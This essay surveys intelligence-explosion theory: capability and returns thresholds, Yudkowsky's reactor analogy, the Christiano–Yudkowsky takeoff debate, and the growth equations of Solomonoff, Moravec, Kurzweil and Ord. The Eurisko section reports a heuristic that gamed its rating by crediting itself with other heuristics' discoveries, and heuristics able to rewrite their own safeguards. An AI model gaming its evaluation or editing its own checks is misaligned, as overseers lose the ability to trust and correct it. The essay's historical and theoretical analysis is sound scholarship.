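| 1.5 times as much | 12 | 9 | 6.8 | 5.1 |
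| Twice as much | 12 | 12 | 12 | 12 |
| 3 times as much | 12 | 18 | 27 | 40.5 |

The AI is equally independent of people in all three rows, so it has passed the capability threshold in each. In the bottom row it is below the returns threshold, and its progress slows even though it never stops improving.

The returns threshold could also come first. Before AI can run the research alone, people and AI tools might together form a loop in which each improvement more than makes up for the growing difficulty.

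In *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, Eth and Davidson (2025) treated the two questions separately. They assumed that AI had automated AI research, then asked whether the feedback would overcome diminishing returns. They thought the evidence suggested it could.

### How able would the AI have to be?

Yudkowsky called Good's ultraintelligent machine sufficient for an intelligence explosion but "far more than necessary". Being bad at charming people would hardly stop an AI that was superb at computer science from designing a successor.

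To find an upper limit for the threshold, Yudkowsky imagined an AI equivalent of John von Neumann that explored computer science more deeply, and along more parallel lines, than all previous designers. If this AI couldn't build something better than itself, people couldn't either. For a lower limit he looked to natural selection, which has no foresight but produced human beings after trying perhaps 10³⁰ to 10⁴⁰ organisms. An AI would have far fewer tries, so it would need to search more cleverly. Yudkowsky guessed that the true threshold lay between these limits, and admitted that this guess rested mostly on ignorance.

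In a field of 10,000 researchers, a single AI as good as one of them would add only 0.01 per cent to the workforce. The threshold might therefore depend on the number of AIs, and Solomonoff's 1985 milestones included a machine with about the capacity of the whole computer science community. Companies could go from one AI to 10,000 quickly by copying the software, if they had the computers to run the copies. That would double the workforce but probably less than double the output, since researchers get in each other's way and duplicate each other's work.

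Even a very large AI workforce may have to wait for people to choose goals or check results, which is why full automation is a separate candidate for the threshold. If people's decisions take up 5 per cent of the time in a research project, and AI learns to do the other 95 per cent instantly, the project runs 20 times as fast, and no further improvement in the AI can make it faster. Automating the last 5 per cent removes this limit, so progress could jump at the very end of a gradual process.

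Zhang, Yuan and Zhang (2026), in *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models*, proposed an "introspection threshold", which concerns what a system can do with a description of itself. They started from von Neumann's theory of machines that build machines. Von Neumann thought that a machine below some critical size can build only machines simpler than itself, while a machine above that size can build ones that are equally or more complex. His self-reproducing machine carries a description of itself, which it follows to build a new machine and also copies so that the new machine has one too.

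Zhang and his co-authors replaced reproduction with simulation. Using a theorem by the logician Stephen Kleene, they showed that a program can simulate its own code for a limited number of steps, evaluate the result and write a modified version of itself. They conjectured that only a system with this kind of self-reference can keep modifying itself without human help. They did not claim that crossing this introspection threshold guarantees that performance will keep rising, since that depends on how the system judges and chooses its changes.

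Zhang and colleagues concluded that current language models have only "quasi-introspection", or patchy, unreliable self-knowledge. No established evidence shows that these models can read and control their own weights, the numbers that determine their behaviour. When they revise their own answers without outside feedback, the answers usually stop improving after a few rounds.

The formal argument is about a self-contained program that can rewrite every part of itself. AI research in a laboratory may not need that ability. People built today's AI without being able to simulate their own brains. An AI could likewise train a successor, test it and keep it if it did better, without a complete model of either system. If so, AI could drive a takeoff without reaching the introspection threshold.

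### Yudkowsky's nuclear reactor

The best-known illustration of a returns threshold is a nuclear chain reaction. When a neutron splits a uranium atom, the atom releases more neutrons, some of which split further atoms. The multiplication factor k is the average number of neutrons in the next generation for each neutron in this one. Yudkowsky compared k to the return on investing intelligence in making more intelligence.

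A very small difference in k eventually has a large effect. If two piles of uranium each start with a million neutrons, then after 10,000 generations a pile with a k of 0.999 has about 45 neutrons, and a pile with a k of 1.001 has about 22 billion.

Enrico Fermi's team crossed this threshold in a rackets court at the University of Chicago on 2 December 1942. Fermi had calculated that the pile of uranium and graphite bricks would reach it between the 56th and 57th layers. Rods covered with cadmium, which absorbs neutrons, held the reaction back. As the team pulled one rod out in steps, the neutron level rose and levelled off each time. Then Fermi ordered the rod pulled out another twelve inches, and the level kept climbing. It doubled every two minutes for 28 minutes, growing about 16,000-fold before the team shut the pile down.

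The multiplication factor k was only 1.0006, so doubling took about 1,155 generations. This took two minutes because about 0.6 per cent of the neutrons emerge late, which lengthens the average generation. Without these late neutrons, k would have been 0.9946 and the reaction would have died out. If the prompt neutrons alone had given the same k of 1.0006, their number would have doubled every tenth of a second, which is 1,200 times as fast.

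Yudkowsky described three possibilities for AI on this model:

- In an "intelligence fizzle", k is below 1. Returns might grow only as the logarithm of the work put in, for example. In that case 1,000 units of work yield a gain of 6.908, reinvesting the gain raises it to 6.915, and further rounds add almost nothing.
- In an "intelligence combustion", k is slightly above 1. AI gradually speeds up the whole economy, and no single system contributes more than a small part.
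- In an "intelligence explosion", k is well above 1 and the generations are short. An AI rewrites its software or gains access to more computers without having to wait for new chip factories.

He expected the explosion, but he did not offer the reactor as evidence for it. He noted that Fermi understood uranium well enough to predict the layer at which the pile would go critical, whereas nobody understands minds that well. He added that an AI might look for ways around an obstacle, while uranium bricks don't push the cadmium rod back out.

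A more serious difference is that physics fixes a reactor's k, while returns to research may change with every discovery. In a pile as weak as Fermi's, k depends on the bricks and the rods and is practically the same for a thousand neutrons as for a billion. Returns to research fall if the remaining problems get harder faster than the researchers get better, and they rise if a cleverer researcher finds kinds of improvement that nobody had thought of. If the second improvement is 1.2 times as large as the first, the third is 1.15 times as large as the second, and the ratio keeps falling by 0.05 each time, the improvements grow to about 1.6 times the size of the first and then shrink. An AI on this path crosses the threshold but soon falls back below it.

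Neutrons also disappear, whereas knowledge mostly lasts. A reactor's chain reaction dies out when k is below 1, but if returns to AI research are too low, the AI keeps the ability it already has and only its further gains dwindle.

### Eurisko, a program that worked on its own rules

Douglas Lenat, a computer scientist at Stanford University, had tried something like self-improvement decades earlier. His program AM, short for Automated Mathematician, started with 115 concepts from set theory and a few hundred heuristics, or rules of thumb, for finding new concepts. It rediscovered arithmetic and prime numbers, but after about 200 discoveries it began to find fewer good concepts. Johnson (1984), in *Eurisko, the Computer with a Mind of its Own*, reported that the share of good concepts among its results fell from 62.5 per cent to less than 10 per cent.

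Lenat's explanation was that heuristics written for sets did not suit the numbers AM had gone on to discover. He therefore designed a successor, Eurisko, that treated heuristics as concepts too, so it could test them, combine them and use them to find better ones. In theory, this is recursive self-improvement even in Yudkowsky's demanding sense, because the program worked on its own ability to improve.

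Eurisko's one great success was at Traveller, a game of space battles. It won the American championship in 1981 with a fleet it had developed over about 10,000 simulated fights. The organisers changed the rules for 1982 and announced them only about a week in advance. Eurisko won again because its more general heuristics still worked, so in a modest way it had learned to learn faster. Lenat helped by looking through the results each morning and weeding out mistakes, and he credited himself with 60 per cent of the first victory.

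Progress in other fields was slower. Lenat reported in *EURISKO* (1983) that about 500 hours on mathematics produced 200 interesting new concepts. Eleven of them were valuable heuristics, but none was a powerful new rule specific to set theory or number theory. Eurisko could also alter its own control code, but doing so "has always resulted in bugs".

One new heuristic quickly earned almost the highest possible rating. Lenat found that it did nothing except add its own name to the list of discoverers whenever another heuristic made a valuable conjecture. Because the heuristics could change any safeguard he wrote, he had to prevent them from modifying a small part of the program.

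Lenat thought the main difficulty was how the program represented its rules. A small change usually breaks a page of code but often turns a short rule into another sensible one. Eurisko did better after he split its heuristics into many small parts, cutting the average piece of code from 60 lines to three. The program later learned to define some new kinds of parts itself, but the initial redesign was largely human work.

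Eurisko is evidence against the idea that growth takes off once a program works on its own methods. Eurisko worked on its own methods, but its gains never began to compound. It is weaker evidence about more capable AI, because it could do only a small part of what an AI researcher does. Anyone who puts the capability threshold at human level would have expected it to stall.

### Sudden or gradual?

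The AI researcher Paul Christiano agreed that AI might greatly accelerate its own development but did not expect this to begin suddenly. Christiano (2018) argued in *Takeoff speeds* that somebody will build a slightly worse version of a powerful AI before anybody builds the powerful one. AI that is mediocre at improving itself should therefore come before AI that is great at it, and should have transformed the world by the time the better AI arrives. He predicted that the world economy would double over some four-year period before it first doubled in a single year. Even this comparatively "slow" takeoff would require growth of about 19 per cent a year.

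Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021) argued about the essay online, much as Hanson and Yudkowsky had in 2008. Yudkowsky answered the point about mediocre self-improvers with the analogy of a nuclear reactor. A k of 0.999 is only slightly worse than a k of 1.001, but the chain reaction dies out at the first value and grows exponentially at the second.

His strongest example was the human brain. He said that chimpanzees have at least 95 per cent of its machinery but less than 10 per cent of the human impact on the world. Human brains evolved for tasks such as chipping stone axes and outwitting other people, but turned out to be general enough to build nuclear reactors. He also pointed to inventions such as the Wright brothers' Flyer, whose earlier prototypes were not aeroplanes that flew 80 per cent slower. Nobody launched a currency a year before Bitcoin with 95 per cent of its ideas and 10 per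 cent of its transactions. DeepMind's Go program, AlphaGo, added little to earlier AI technology but broke the trend in playing strength.

Christiano replied that evolution had not selected chimpanzees for usefulness. The abilities a process selects for can improve smoothly while others change abruptly, and AI companies select for usefulness. He thought AlphaGo looked like a jump because a large laboratory had entered a field in which single programmers had been setting the standard, and that this could hardly happen again in an industry that had already spent trillions. As an example of steady improvement, he pointed to language models, which got better with each increase in size. He also expected poor coding assistants to give way to slightly less poor ones, which would considerably speed up programming well before any takeoff.

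Christiano also asked why AI would overtake human researchers only once it could double its ability in ten seconds, rather than as soon as it was about as fast as they were. Suppose that AI contributes 1 per cent as much to research as people do, and that its contribution doubles every year. Total research is then 1.32 times the human level after five years, 1.64 times after six and 2.28 times after seven. AI overtakes people during the seventh year, without a sudden jump in total research. He expected progress to speed up sharply after that, and imagined research doubling in speed, then doubling again within six months, and again within three.

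Yudkowsky thought the point about evolution missed what mattered, which was that evolution had found a small change to a brain that opened up many new abilities at once. AI developers might find such a change too. He also doubted that investors would fund every promising approach. The Wright brothers accounted for a tiny part of all spending on transport, and the decisive AI might likewise be an odd prototype at the edge of a huge industry.

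Several of the inventions Yudkowsky cites started working suddenly, but that doesn't show that they started to matter suddenly. The Wright brothers' first powered flight covered 120 feet, and they needed almost two more years to fly 24 miles. Christiano similarly argued that the first version of a piece of software usually appears somewhat before the software would be a very big deal. The comparison with chimpanzees is harder to answer. Christiano explains why evolution might have produced a jump, but he doesn't show that engineers would avoid one.

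The reactor analogy gives Yudkowsky less support than it seems to. A pile below the threshold still multiplies the stray neutrons that uranium constantly gives off, by about 10 times when k is 0.9, 100 times at 0.99 and 1,000 times at 0.999. This is why the readings on Fermi's instruments rose to a higher level each time the rod moved, long before the reaction could sustain itself. In AI research, human researchers correspond to the stray neutrons, so a loop close to the returns threshold should already be multiplying their work many times over. People would miss this warning only if AI's ability jumped over the last stretch before the threshold, and to argue for such a jump Yudkowsky has to rely on his comparison between humans and chimpanzees.

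Christiano and Yudkowsky struggled to agree on a bet. Christiano suggested that the world economy would grow by 10 per cent in a single year before any catastrophe. Yudkowsky conceded that such growth, if AI clearly caused it, would look like the start of the scenario Christiano expected. But he expected regulation and bureaucracy to hide most of AI's economic effect until very late, and they found no comparable event that would support Yudkowsky's view much before the takeoff.

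## Growth equations that reach infinity

Ray Solomonoff put a runaway into equations decades before Yudkowsky and Christiano argued about one in words. Solomonoff (1985), in *The time scale of artificial intelligence*, divided the progress of AI into seven milestones:

- A: the Dartmouth summer meeting of 1956, where modern AI research began.
- B: a general theory of problem solving.
- C: a machine that can usefully work on improving itself, which Eurisko had not managed.
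- D: a machine that can read almost any English text and use what it learns.
- E: a machine with roughly human problem-solving ability in fields such as mathematics and science.
- F: a machine with about the capacity of the whole computer science community.
- G: a machine with many times that capacity.

He regarded B as the main bottleneck and thought it would most likely take 2 to 25 years. C and D might follow five or ten years later, and E a few years after that. He allowed about ten more years for F, because people can copy a trained machine cheaply and the price of hardware was halving every four years.

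### Solomonoff's infinity point

Solomonoff's equations describe what happens once machines join the human researchers. They use five symbols:

- t is the time in years.
- c is the size of the computer science community, people and machines together. It equals 1 at the start, when the community is all human.
- x is the computing power that a dollar buys, also set to 1 at the start.
- R is the yearly spending on AI computers. If R is 1, a year's spending at the starting price buys machines equal to the whole human community.
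- A is a constant that sets the pace of hardware progress.

The community grows by as much computing power as the money buys:

dc/dt = Rx

The growth rate of x is proportional to the size of the community:

d(ln x)/dt = Ac

If c stayed at 1, x would double every (ln 2)/A years. Solomonoff wanted a doubling time of four years, so he set A to (ln 2)/4, or about 0.1733. The two equations form a loop, because a larger community makes computing costs fall faster, and cheaper computing enlarges the community.

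To combine them, rewrite the equation for x as dx/dt = Acx and divide it by dc/dt = Rx. Time drops out, leaving dx/dc = Ac/R. Since x and c both start at 1, this gives x = 1 + A(c² − 1)/(2R). Putting this into the equation for c gives

dc/dt = A(c² − 1)/2 + R.

A large community that doubles in size grows about four times as fast because of the c² term, which also makes c infinite at a finite date. A small increase dc takes dc divided by the speed of growth, so the total time is the integral of 1/(A(c² − 1)/2 + R) from c = 1 to infinity. The exact values of this integral are slightly lower than the times Solomonoff printed.

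| Spending R | Solomonoff's time to infinity | Value of the integral |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.62 years | 4.5 years |
| 0.1 | 11.11 years | 11.0 years |
| 0.01 | 21.51 years | 21.4 years |

Spending a hundredth as much makes the wait less than five times as long, because computing keeps getting cheaper in the meantime.

Solomonoff used the middle row for his forecast. He guessed that hardware equal to a human brain cost $10 million in 1985. Matching the field would take about ten thousand such machines, or $100 billion. Forty years of falling prices would bring this down to $100 million. Spending $10 million a year from then on corresponds to an R of 0.1, which puts the "infinity point" at about 2036. In an afterthought, he said a machine equal to a brain might cost 3 to 10 times as much as he had assumed. But he thought he had overestimated the hardware needed to match the field by at least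 as much, since the parts of one large machine can share ideas far better than separate people can.

The equation gives the following course for R = 0.1:

| Size of the community | Years since the start | Time left before infinity | Price of computing halves every |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 11 years | 4 years |
| 2 | 5.3 | 5.7 years | 2 years |
| 10 | 9.8 | 14 months | 5 months |
| 100 | 10.9 | 6 weeks | 2 weeks |
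| 1,000 | 11.0 | 4 days | 35 hours |

Solomonoff did not expect growth to reach infinity. He wrote that infinities in science usually indicate "a breakdown of the validity of the equations". He conceded that infinity was "a bit high" and predicted growth by a factor of at least 100, which was enough for milestone G. He thought a community of that size might give people a century's worth of inventions in a single year.

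Even this more modest forecast is right only if the equations hold until the price of computing halves every two weeks, and designing and making new chips takes far longer than that. Solomonoff saw that the weak point was the assumption that prices would keep falling. Earlier price drops had depended on radically new technologies, from vacuum tubes to transistors to integrated circuits. He could see several more coming, but for those not yet discovered, he admitted he had only "a faith based on performance of the past".

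### Moravec's simpler equations

Moravec (1999), in *Simple Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity*, left out the spending. He wrote W for the world's knowledge and V for the speed of its computers, and chose units in which every constant equals 1. He assumed that each added unit of knowledge multiplies computer speed by the same factor, so V = e^W. The result depends on who does the research. In the table, time t is negative before the date when the equations reach infinity.

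| Researchers | Growth of knowledge | Speed of computers |
|---|---|---|
| People | dW/dt = 1 | V = e^t, an ordinary exponential |
| Computers | dW/dt = V | V = −1/t, infinite at t = 0 |
| Both | dW/dt = 1 + V | V = 1/(e^(−t) − 1), infinite at t = 0 |

Moravec considered the last case the most realistic. In it, computers contribute as much to research as people do when V = 1, which happens 0.69 units of time before V reaches infinity. Computer speed took exactly that long to double when people did practically all the research. If speed used to double every two years, computers would match people's contribution two years before V reached infinity.

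Moravec thought that V = e^W was "surely too optimistic". He had pictured independent inventions, such as a quicker way to sort data and a more compact circuit, each of which multiplies the benefit of the others. But much new knowledge replaces old knowledge instead of adding to it, and searching a larger store of knowledge takes more computing. He therefore tried weaker assumptions. Growth still reaches infinity if V grows only as e raised to the square root of W, but the infinity disappears and growth is exponential if V equals W.

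W again reaches infinity in a finite time if V equals W². Moravec justified the square by supposing that knowledge increases both the power of each computer and the number of computers. With people still contributing, the equation is dW/dt = 1 + W². Its solution, W = tan t, reaches infinity at t = π/2, or about 1.57. He had expected that growth between V = W and V = W² would not reach infinity in a finite time.

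Moravec (2003), in *SIMPLER Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity*, explored this gap with a family of power laws whose exponents come closer to 1 as n increases:

dx/dt = x^((n+1)/n).

If x starts at 1, the solution is

x(t) = (n/(n − t))^n,

which is infinite at t = n. For n = 10 the exponent is 1.1, and the solution compares with an ordinary exponential as follows:

| t | Exponent 1 | Exponent 1.1 |
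|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.7 | 2.9 |
| 2 | 7.4 | 9.3 |
| 5 | 148 | 1,024 |
| 9 | 8,103 | 10 billion |
| 10 | 22,026 | Infinite |

As n increases, the exponent gets closer to 1 and x reaches infinity later, but always at a finite time. With an exponent of 1.01, x reaches infinity at t = 100. But it has already passed 10⁴³ by t = 63, and almost any real quantity would have hit some limit before then, so the infinity has hardly any practical meaning when the exponent is this close to 1.

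### The growth exponent p

The general form of these power laws is

dA/dt = kA^p,

where A now stands for AI capability, k sets the pace and p is the growth exponent. When A doubles, its speed of growth increases by a factor of 2^p, but the next doubling requires twice as large a gain. Each doubling therefore takes 2^(1−p) times as long as the one before.

- If p is below 1, each doubling takes longer than the last, so growth is slower than exponential. When p is ½, for example, A eventually grows with the square of time.
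- If p equals 1, every doubling takes the same time and growth is exponential.
- If p is above 1, the doublings get shorter by a constant factor, and their total duration is finite. A becomes infinite at time 1/((p − 1)kA₀^(p−1)), where A₀ is the starting value.

With p = 2, each doubling takes half as long as the last, as in the series Yudkowsky used in 1996. With p = 1.1, each takes about 93 per cent as long. In Moravec's example, the first takes 0.67 units of time and all of them together take exactly 10. (The exponent p is not the same number as the research returns r, which measure how much research each doubling of software efficiency needs, although both have a threshold at 1.)

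*The Singularity Has a Distribution* (Li, Gao and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with p = 1.39, in which AI software starts out improving at a rate that would double its quality every 4.5 months. If it kept that rate, it would be 13 times as good after 16.65 months, but with p = 1.39 its quality reaches infinity by then. The paper presents this as an illustration, not a forecast.

Growth can reach infinity in finite time without following the power law exactly. *A Mathematical Framework for AI Singularity* (Jafari, Ozcinar and Anbarjafari, 2025) shows that if A always grows at least as fast as kA^p, with p above 1, it reaches infinity no later than the time given by the formula. If A never grows faster than a fixed multiple of A, it remains finite at every finite time.

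### A test for any growth law

Growth need not depend on a power of A at all. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, published in August 2026, the philosopher Toby Ord considered the more general equation dA/dt = f(A), where f can be any function that stays positive. As with Solomonoff's equation, a small step dA takes a time of dA/f(A), so the time to infinity is

t* = ∫ dA/f(A), from A₀ to infinity.

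If this integral converges, meaning it adds up to a finite number, A becomes infinite at that time; otherwise, A is finite at every date. Ceballos-Lira, Macías-Díaz and Villa (2010), in *A generalization of Osgood's test and a comparison criterion for integral equations*, credit this test to the mathematician William Osgood, who published it in 1898.

For kA^p, the integral converges only when p is above 1, so every power law that produces faster-than-exponential growth also reaches infinity in finite time. Some other functions produce faster-than-exponential growth without doing so. One example is f(A) = A log A, with the natural logarithm and a starting value above 1. Its growth rate, f(A)/A, is log A, which eventually exceeds any fixed number, so growth is super-exponential. The integral of 1/(A log A) is log(log A), which rises so slowly that it is only 5.4 when A is 10¹⁰⁰, but it has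 no upper limit, so A never reaches infinity in finite time.

The solution shows the same thing. Let B = log A. Then dB/dt equals f(A)/A, which is B itself, so B grows exponentially and

A(t) = A₀^(e^t).

This is a double exponential. If A starts at 2, it has 45 digits at t = 5 and 6,631 digits at t = 10, but it is finite at every date.

A slight change to the function brings the infinity back. Moravec had noticed this in 2003 when he compared two equations, both with x = 1 at t = 0:

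| t | dx/dt = x(1 + log x) | dx/dt = x(1 + (log x)²) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.6 | 4.7 |
| 1.5 | 33 | 1.3 million |
| 1.57 | 45 | Infinite |

At t = 1, the quantity that is about to become infinite is still smaller than the one that never will. Ord concludes more generally that measurements over a limited range can't establish whether growth leads to infinity, because the integral depends on the values of f all the way to infinity. His example is a measure of intelligence that grows by 10 per cent one month, 20 per cent the next and 30 per cent the month after. If its growth rate keeps rising this way, it grows super-exponentially but never reaches infinity.

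This limits the usefulness of a proposal by Jafari and colleagues that companies estimate p from records of how quickly their AI improves as it becomes more capable. Ord would count a measured value above 1 as only limited evidence for a runaway, because p may not stay above 1.

The test is useful because its result often doesn't depend on how people measure capability. Chess programs have improved roughly linearly on the Elo scale, the usual rating system for players. But Elo is logarithmic, so the same programs have improved exponentially when measured by their odds of beating a fixed opponent. Whether progress counts as exponential therefore depends partly on the choice of measure. A finite-time singularity depends less on that choice, because a quantity and its logarithm become infinite at the same moment.

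### Kurzweil's preference for A log A

Moravec wrote his 2003 note around the time of a discussion with Kurzweil and Vinge about these equations. Kurzweil doubted that anyone could justify an exponent above 1 on theoretical grounds. Ord reports that Kurzweil found it hard to explain how to get "infinite knowledge, or infinite information processing, from a finite world". Kurzweil preferred A log A, which gives the double exponential growth he believed he saw in historical data.

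Kurzweil derived the logarithm from the value of networks. He argued that if the internet doubles in size, its value to each user rises but does not double. He took the value to each user to be proportional to log n, where n is the number of users, which makes the total value proportional to n log n. He used this reasoning again in *The Law of Accelerating Returns Revisited*, an appendix to *The Singularity Is Near* (2005). There he gave several equations with a finite-time singularity, including dW/dt = C^W, where W is knowledge and C is a constant above 1, but set them aside in favour of dW/dt = W + W log W.

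The appendix also derives a double exponential without the network argument. It assumes that knowledge grows in proportion to itself and to the resources that people devote to computing, and that these resources grow exponentially. Sandberg asks why the resources should grow at a steady rate regardless of knowledge. If more knowledge made the economy grow and so paid for more computers, the feedback would produce a finite-time singularity instead.

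A finite world rules out endless double exponential growth too, so finiteness is not a good reason to prefer A log A. A quantity that starts at 2 and grows as 2^(e^t) passes 10⁸⁰, roughly the number of atoms in the observable universe, at t = 5.6. Even an ordinary exponential passes that number by t = 184. All these equations fail at some point in a finite world, and Kurzweil's argument doesn't show which of them is best before then.

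The network argument is more relevant, but it concerns a network's value to its users, and research may not speed up in the same proportion. Ord applies a version directly to AI. Suppose that A is the number of AI researchers, and that each one's output grows with the logarithm of A because they benefit a little from each other's work. Their total output is then proportional to A log A. But Ord calls the range of such functions narrow, because even slightly diminishing returns could push growth out of it.

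That is true eventually, but it may not matter for a long time. Suppose diminishing returns turn A log A into A^0.99 log A. Growth eventually becomes slower than exponential, but the growth rate keeps rising until A reaches about 10⁴³.

### Why a model can fit although its infinity is unreal

Sandberg describes an argument that some economists have used to choose their growth equations. They rule out p above 1 because knowledge would become infinite at a future date, and p below 1 because knowledge would have started from nothing at a definite date in the past. This leaves only exponential growth, where p equals 1. Sandberg objects that the argument requires a highly simplified equation to hold for all time. Newton's theory of gravity also produces infinities, for two points of matter at zero distance, but astronomers still use it to predict the movements of planets.

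An equation that wrongly leaves out a ceiling on growth can still predict almost the whole climb correctly. For example, if A starts at 1 and follows dA/dt = A²/10, with time in years, it becomes infinite after exactly ten years. Multiplying the right-hand side by (1 − A/1,000,000) adds a ceiling of one million. The two versions reach 1,000 about half an hour apart, after nearly ten years of growth. When the original equation reaches infinity, the version with the ceiling has reached about 87,000, and it passes 500,000 about an hour later.

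The example also shows why proving that a singularity is impossible tells us little about the future. Jafari and colleagues list physical limits that would prevent one, such as a data centre's power supply and the minimum energy needed to erase a bit of information. Any firm ceiling rules out infinite growth, but a ceiling at twice the present level leads to a very different future from one at a million times that level. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, a working paper of September 2026 by Alan Chan, Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and others, uses a growth equation of this kind and treats its infinity as the point where the model breaks down.

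Some measures of progress can really reach infinity, but only because of how they are defined. One common measure of reliability is the average number of tasks a system completes between failures. It is 100 for a system that fails 1 per cent of the time, and 1,000 for one that fails 0.1 per cent of the time. If the failure rate falls to zero on some date, the measure becomes infinite then, though the system has only stopped making mistakes on those tasks. Ord gives this example and warns that "time horizons", which measure the length of the tasks an AI can complete, could become infinite in much the same way without the AI matching people at everything.

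The date of an infinity is also less precise than the equations suggest. Li and colleagues replaced smooth growth with separate improvements that arrive at random, more and more often as the AI gets better. This does not change the threshold, since the model still reaches infinity if p is above 1 and never does otherwise. But it turns the date of 16.65 months into a range, whose width depends on the size of the improvements:

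| Size of each improvement | Range that contains 90 per cent of outcomes |
|---|---|
| 1 per cent | 15.5 to 17.9 months |
| A doubling | 9.7 to 31.9 months |
| Tenfold | 6.9 to 57 months |

As the date approaches, observers' uncertainty about it shrinks only in proportion to the time left, even if they know all the parameters.

They may also notice the acceleration late. Li and colleagues imagined observers who see every improvement arrive and know both the initial pace and how much each improvement would speed up the next if growth were accelerating. If each improvement is 1 per cent, they need to see 130 to tell acceleration from a steady pace with a 5 per cent chance of error. This takes 6.6 months on average and leaves about ten months before capability reaches infinity. If each improvement doubles the AI's capability, they need to see nine, which takes 17.3 months and leaves less than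 two. By then the AI is 512 times as capable as when they began watching.

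## How the length of each improvement cycle limits growth

In the growth equations of Solomonoff, Moravec and Kurzweil, each improvement immediately helps with the next. In practice, people or AIs must design, train, test and deploy a new system before it can do any research. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, Toby Ord argues that whether growth can reach infinity depends largely on this delay, and that recent models have neglected it.

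Ord compares the improvement cycle to a microphone that picks up sound from its own loudspeaker. The sound gets louder each time it travels from the speaker back to the microphone. If the two are 30 metres apart, each trip takes about a tenth of a second, which is short enough for a smooth equation to describe the rising volume well enough. Each cycle of AI research can take months or years, so a smooth equation can be badly wrong about its growth.

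The **generation time** is the length of one improvement cycle, from an AI system to its improved successor. It depends on what the AI improves. In Ord's examples, a successor to the extreme-ultraviolet machines that print today's most advanced chips takes decades, and a better way of pretraining a model (the long first stage of its training) takes months. A better "scaffold", the software that surrounds a model and gives it tools and instructions, may take only seconds.

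### Why cycles of fixed length never reach infinity

Take the equation dA/dt = A², where ability A starts at 1 and one unit of time is one cycle. The smooth version reaches infinity after exactly one cycle. Now suppose that the AI improves in steps, and that each cycle adds A² to A:

Aₙ₊₁ = Aₙ + Aₙ²

After one cycle, when the smooth version is infinite, the stepped version has reached 2. It then goes to 6, 42, 1,806 and 3,263,442, and passes ten trillion on the sixth cycle. This growth is roughly double exponential, but the value remains finite at every date.

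Even with larger steps, total growth by any given date is finite, because only a finite number of cycles can end before then and each adds a finite amount. The cycles can vary in length, as long as there is a minimum. If none is shorter than a day, for example, at most 366 fit into a year.

In smooth equations, growth is super-exponential but always finite only for a narrow range of functions, such as A log A. Ord argues that once improvement takes time, rising returns normally produce this kind of growth.

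### Ord's theorem

For ability to reach infinity, the cycles must shrink towards zero, and quickly enough. Ord's theorem gives the exact requirement. Ability reaches infinity at a finite date if, and only if, both of these conditions hold:

- The lengths of all the cycles add up to a finite time.
- The gains from all the cycles add up to infinity.

Ord names the condition on time after Zeno, the Greek philosopher who puzzled over how a runner can complete infinitely many steps.

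If the cycle lengths add up to infinity, only finitely many cycles end before any given date, so ability is still finite on that date. If the gains have a finite sum, ability never rises above some fixed level, however many cycles there are. But if the cycle lengths have a finite sum and the gains add up to infinity, infinitely many cycles end within a finite time, and ability passes every finite level.

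Easily meeting one condition can't make up for narrowly failing the other, as Ord shows with two cases. In the first, the nth cycle takes 1/n years and multiplies ability A by 2^A. This AI never reaches infinite ability, because the total time, 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … years, has no upper limit. In the second, the nth cycle takes slightly less time, 1/n^1.01 years, and adds only 1/n to ability. This AI does reach infinite ability, because its cycles add up to about 100.6 years while its gains add up without limit.

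Yet the AI that never reaches infinity grows far faster in any ordinary sense. Its ability starts at 1 and rises to 2, 8, 2,048 and then a number with 620 digits, all within 25 months. The other AI also starts at 1, but after 99 years it is only a little above 400, even though it becomes infinite about 19 months later. The theorem classifies growth by whether it reaches infinity in a finite time, which may reveal very little about growth within a human lifetime.

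### A floor under the cycle

This example again uses Yudkowsky's series, in which each doubling takes half as long as the one before. The first doubling takes 24 months, and each doubling is one improvement cycle. The table compares this series with a version in which no cycle can take less than a month.

| Cycle | Ability afterwards | Ends without a floor | Ends with a one-month floor |
|---|---|---|---|
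| 1 | 2 | Month 24 | Month 24 |
| 2 | 4 | Month 36 | Month 36 |
| 3 | 8 | Month 42 | Month 42 |
| 4 | 16 | Month 45 | Month 45 |
| 5 | 32 | Month 46.5 | Month 46.5 |
| 6 | 64 | Month 47.25 | Month 47.5 |
| 7 | 128 | Month 47.63 | Month 48.5 |
| 18 | 262,144 | 8 minutes before month 48 | Month 59.5 |

The minimum cycle length keeps ability finite, but growth is still fast. Without the minimum, ability reaches infinity at month 48. With it, ability grows to 64 times its starting level by month 47.5 and about 260,000 times its starting level a year later.

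The speed of that growth depends heavily on the floor. If every cycle doubles ability, a six-month floor allows fourfold growth a year, a three-month floor 16-fold, a one-month floor 4,096-fold, and a one-week floor more than a quadrillionfold.

Growth can reach infinity in a finite time only if the cycles keep getting shorter, and the size of each gain hardly matters. A fast takeoff needs either short cycles or large gains. Suppose AI counts as far beyond human ability once it is a thousand times as able as a human researcher. With three-month cycles that each double its ability, this takes about two and a half years. If each cycle multiplies its ability by ten, it takes nine months.

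Doubling time can't replace generation time in this analysis, because it mixes the length of a cycle with the size of the gain. Suppose every cycle takes three months, and successive cycles multiply ability by 2, 4, 16 and 256. The average doubling time falls from three months to six weeks, then about three weeks, then about 11 days. On a chart, it would appear to be heading for zero. Ability still never reaches infinity, because only four cycles fit into a year.

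### How short could the cycles get?

Ord thinks it highly unlikely that the generation time can come arbitrarily close to zero. The most obvious obstacle is training. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) write in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* that large training runs can take three months or more, and they count such slow processes among four frictions that could hold back an explosion.

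They also describe two ways round this obstacle. Developers can keep improving the same model after its main training, without starting from scratch. They can also make training more efficient, so that a new model reaches a given level sooner. Nobody has direct evidence of how far either method can go.

Building chips takes much longer than training models. Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* orders the feedback loops by their delays, from software, which has the shortest, to chip production, which has the longest because it requires new factories. People who expect a fast takeoff therefore usually expect software to drive it.

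Tom Davidson, a researcher at Forethought, examined training as an obstacle more than a year before Ord's paper. His *Will the Need to Retrain AI Models from Scratch Block a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), which he describes as a rough research note, concludes that retraining would delay an explosion but not block it. In a spreadsheet model that starts with 100-day training runs, retraining makes the explosion take about three times as long, and it lasts more than ten months unless the parameters are very extreme. If the first runs take 30 days, the explosion takes about twice as long and lasts more than seven months.

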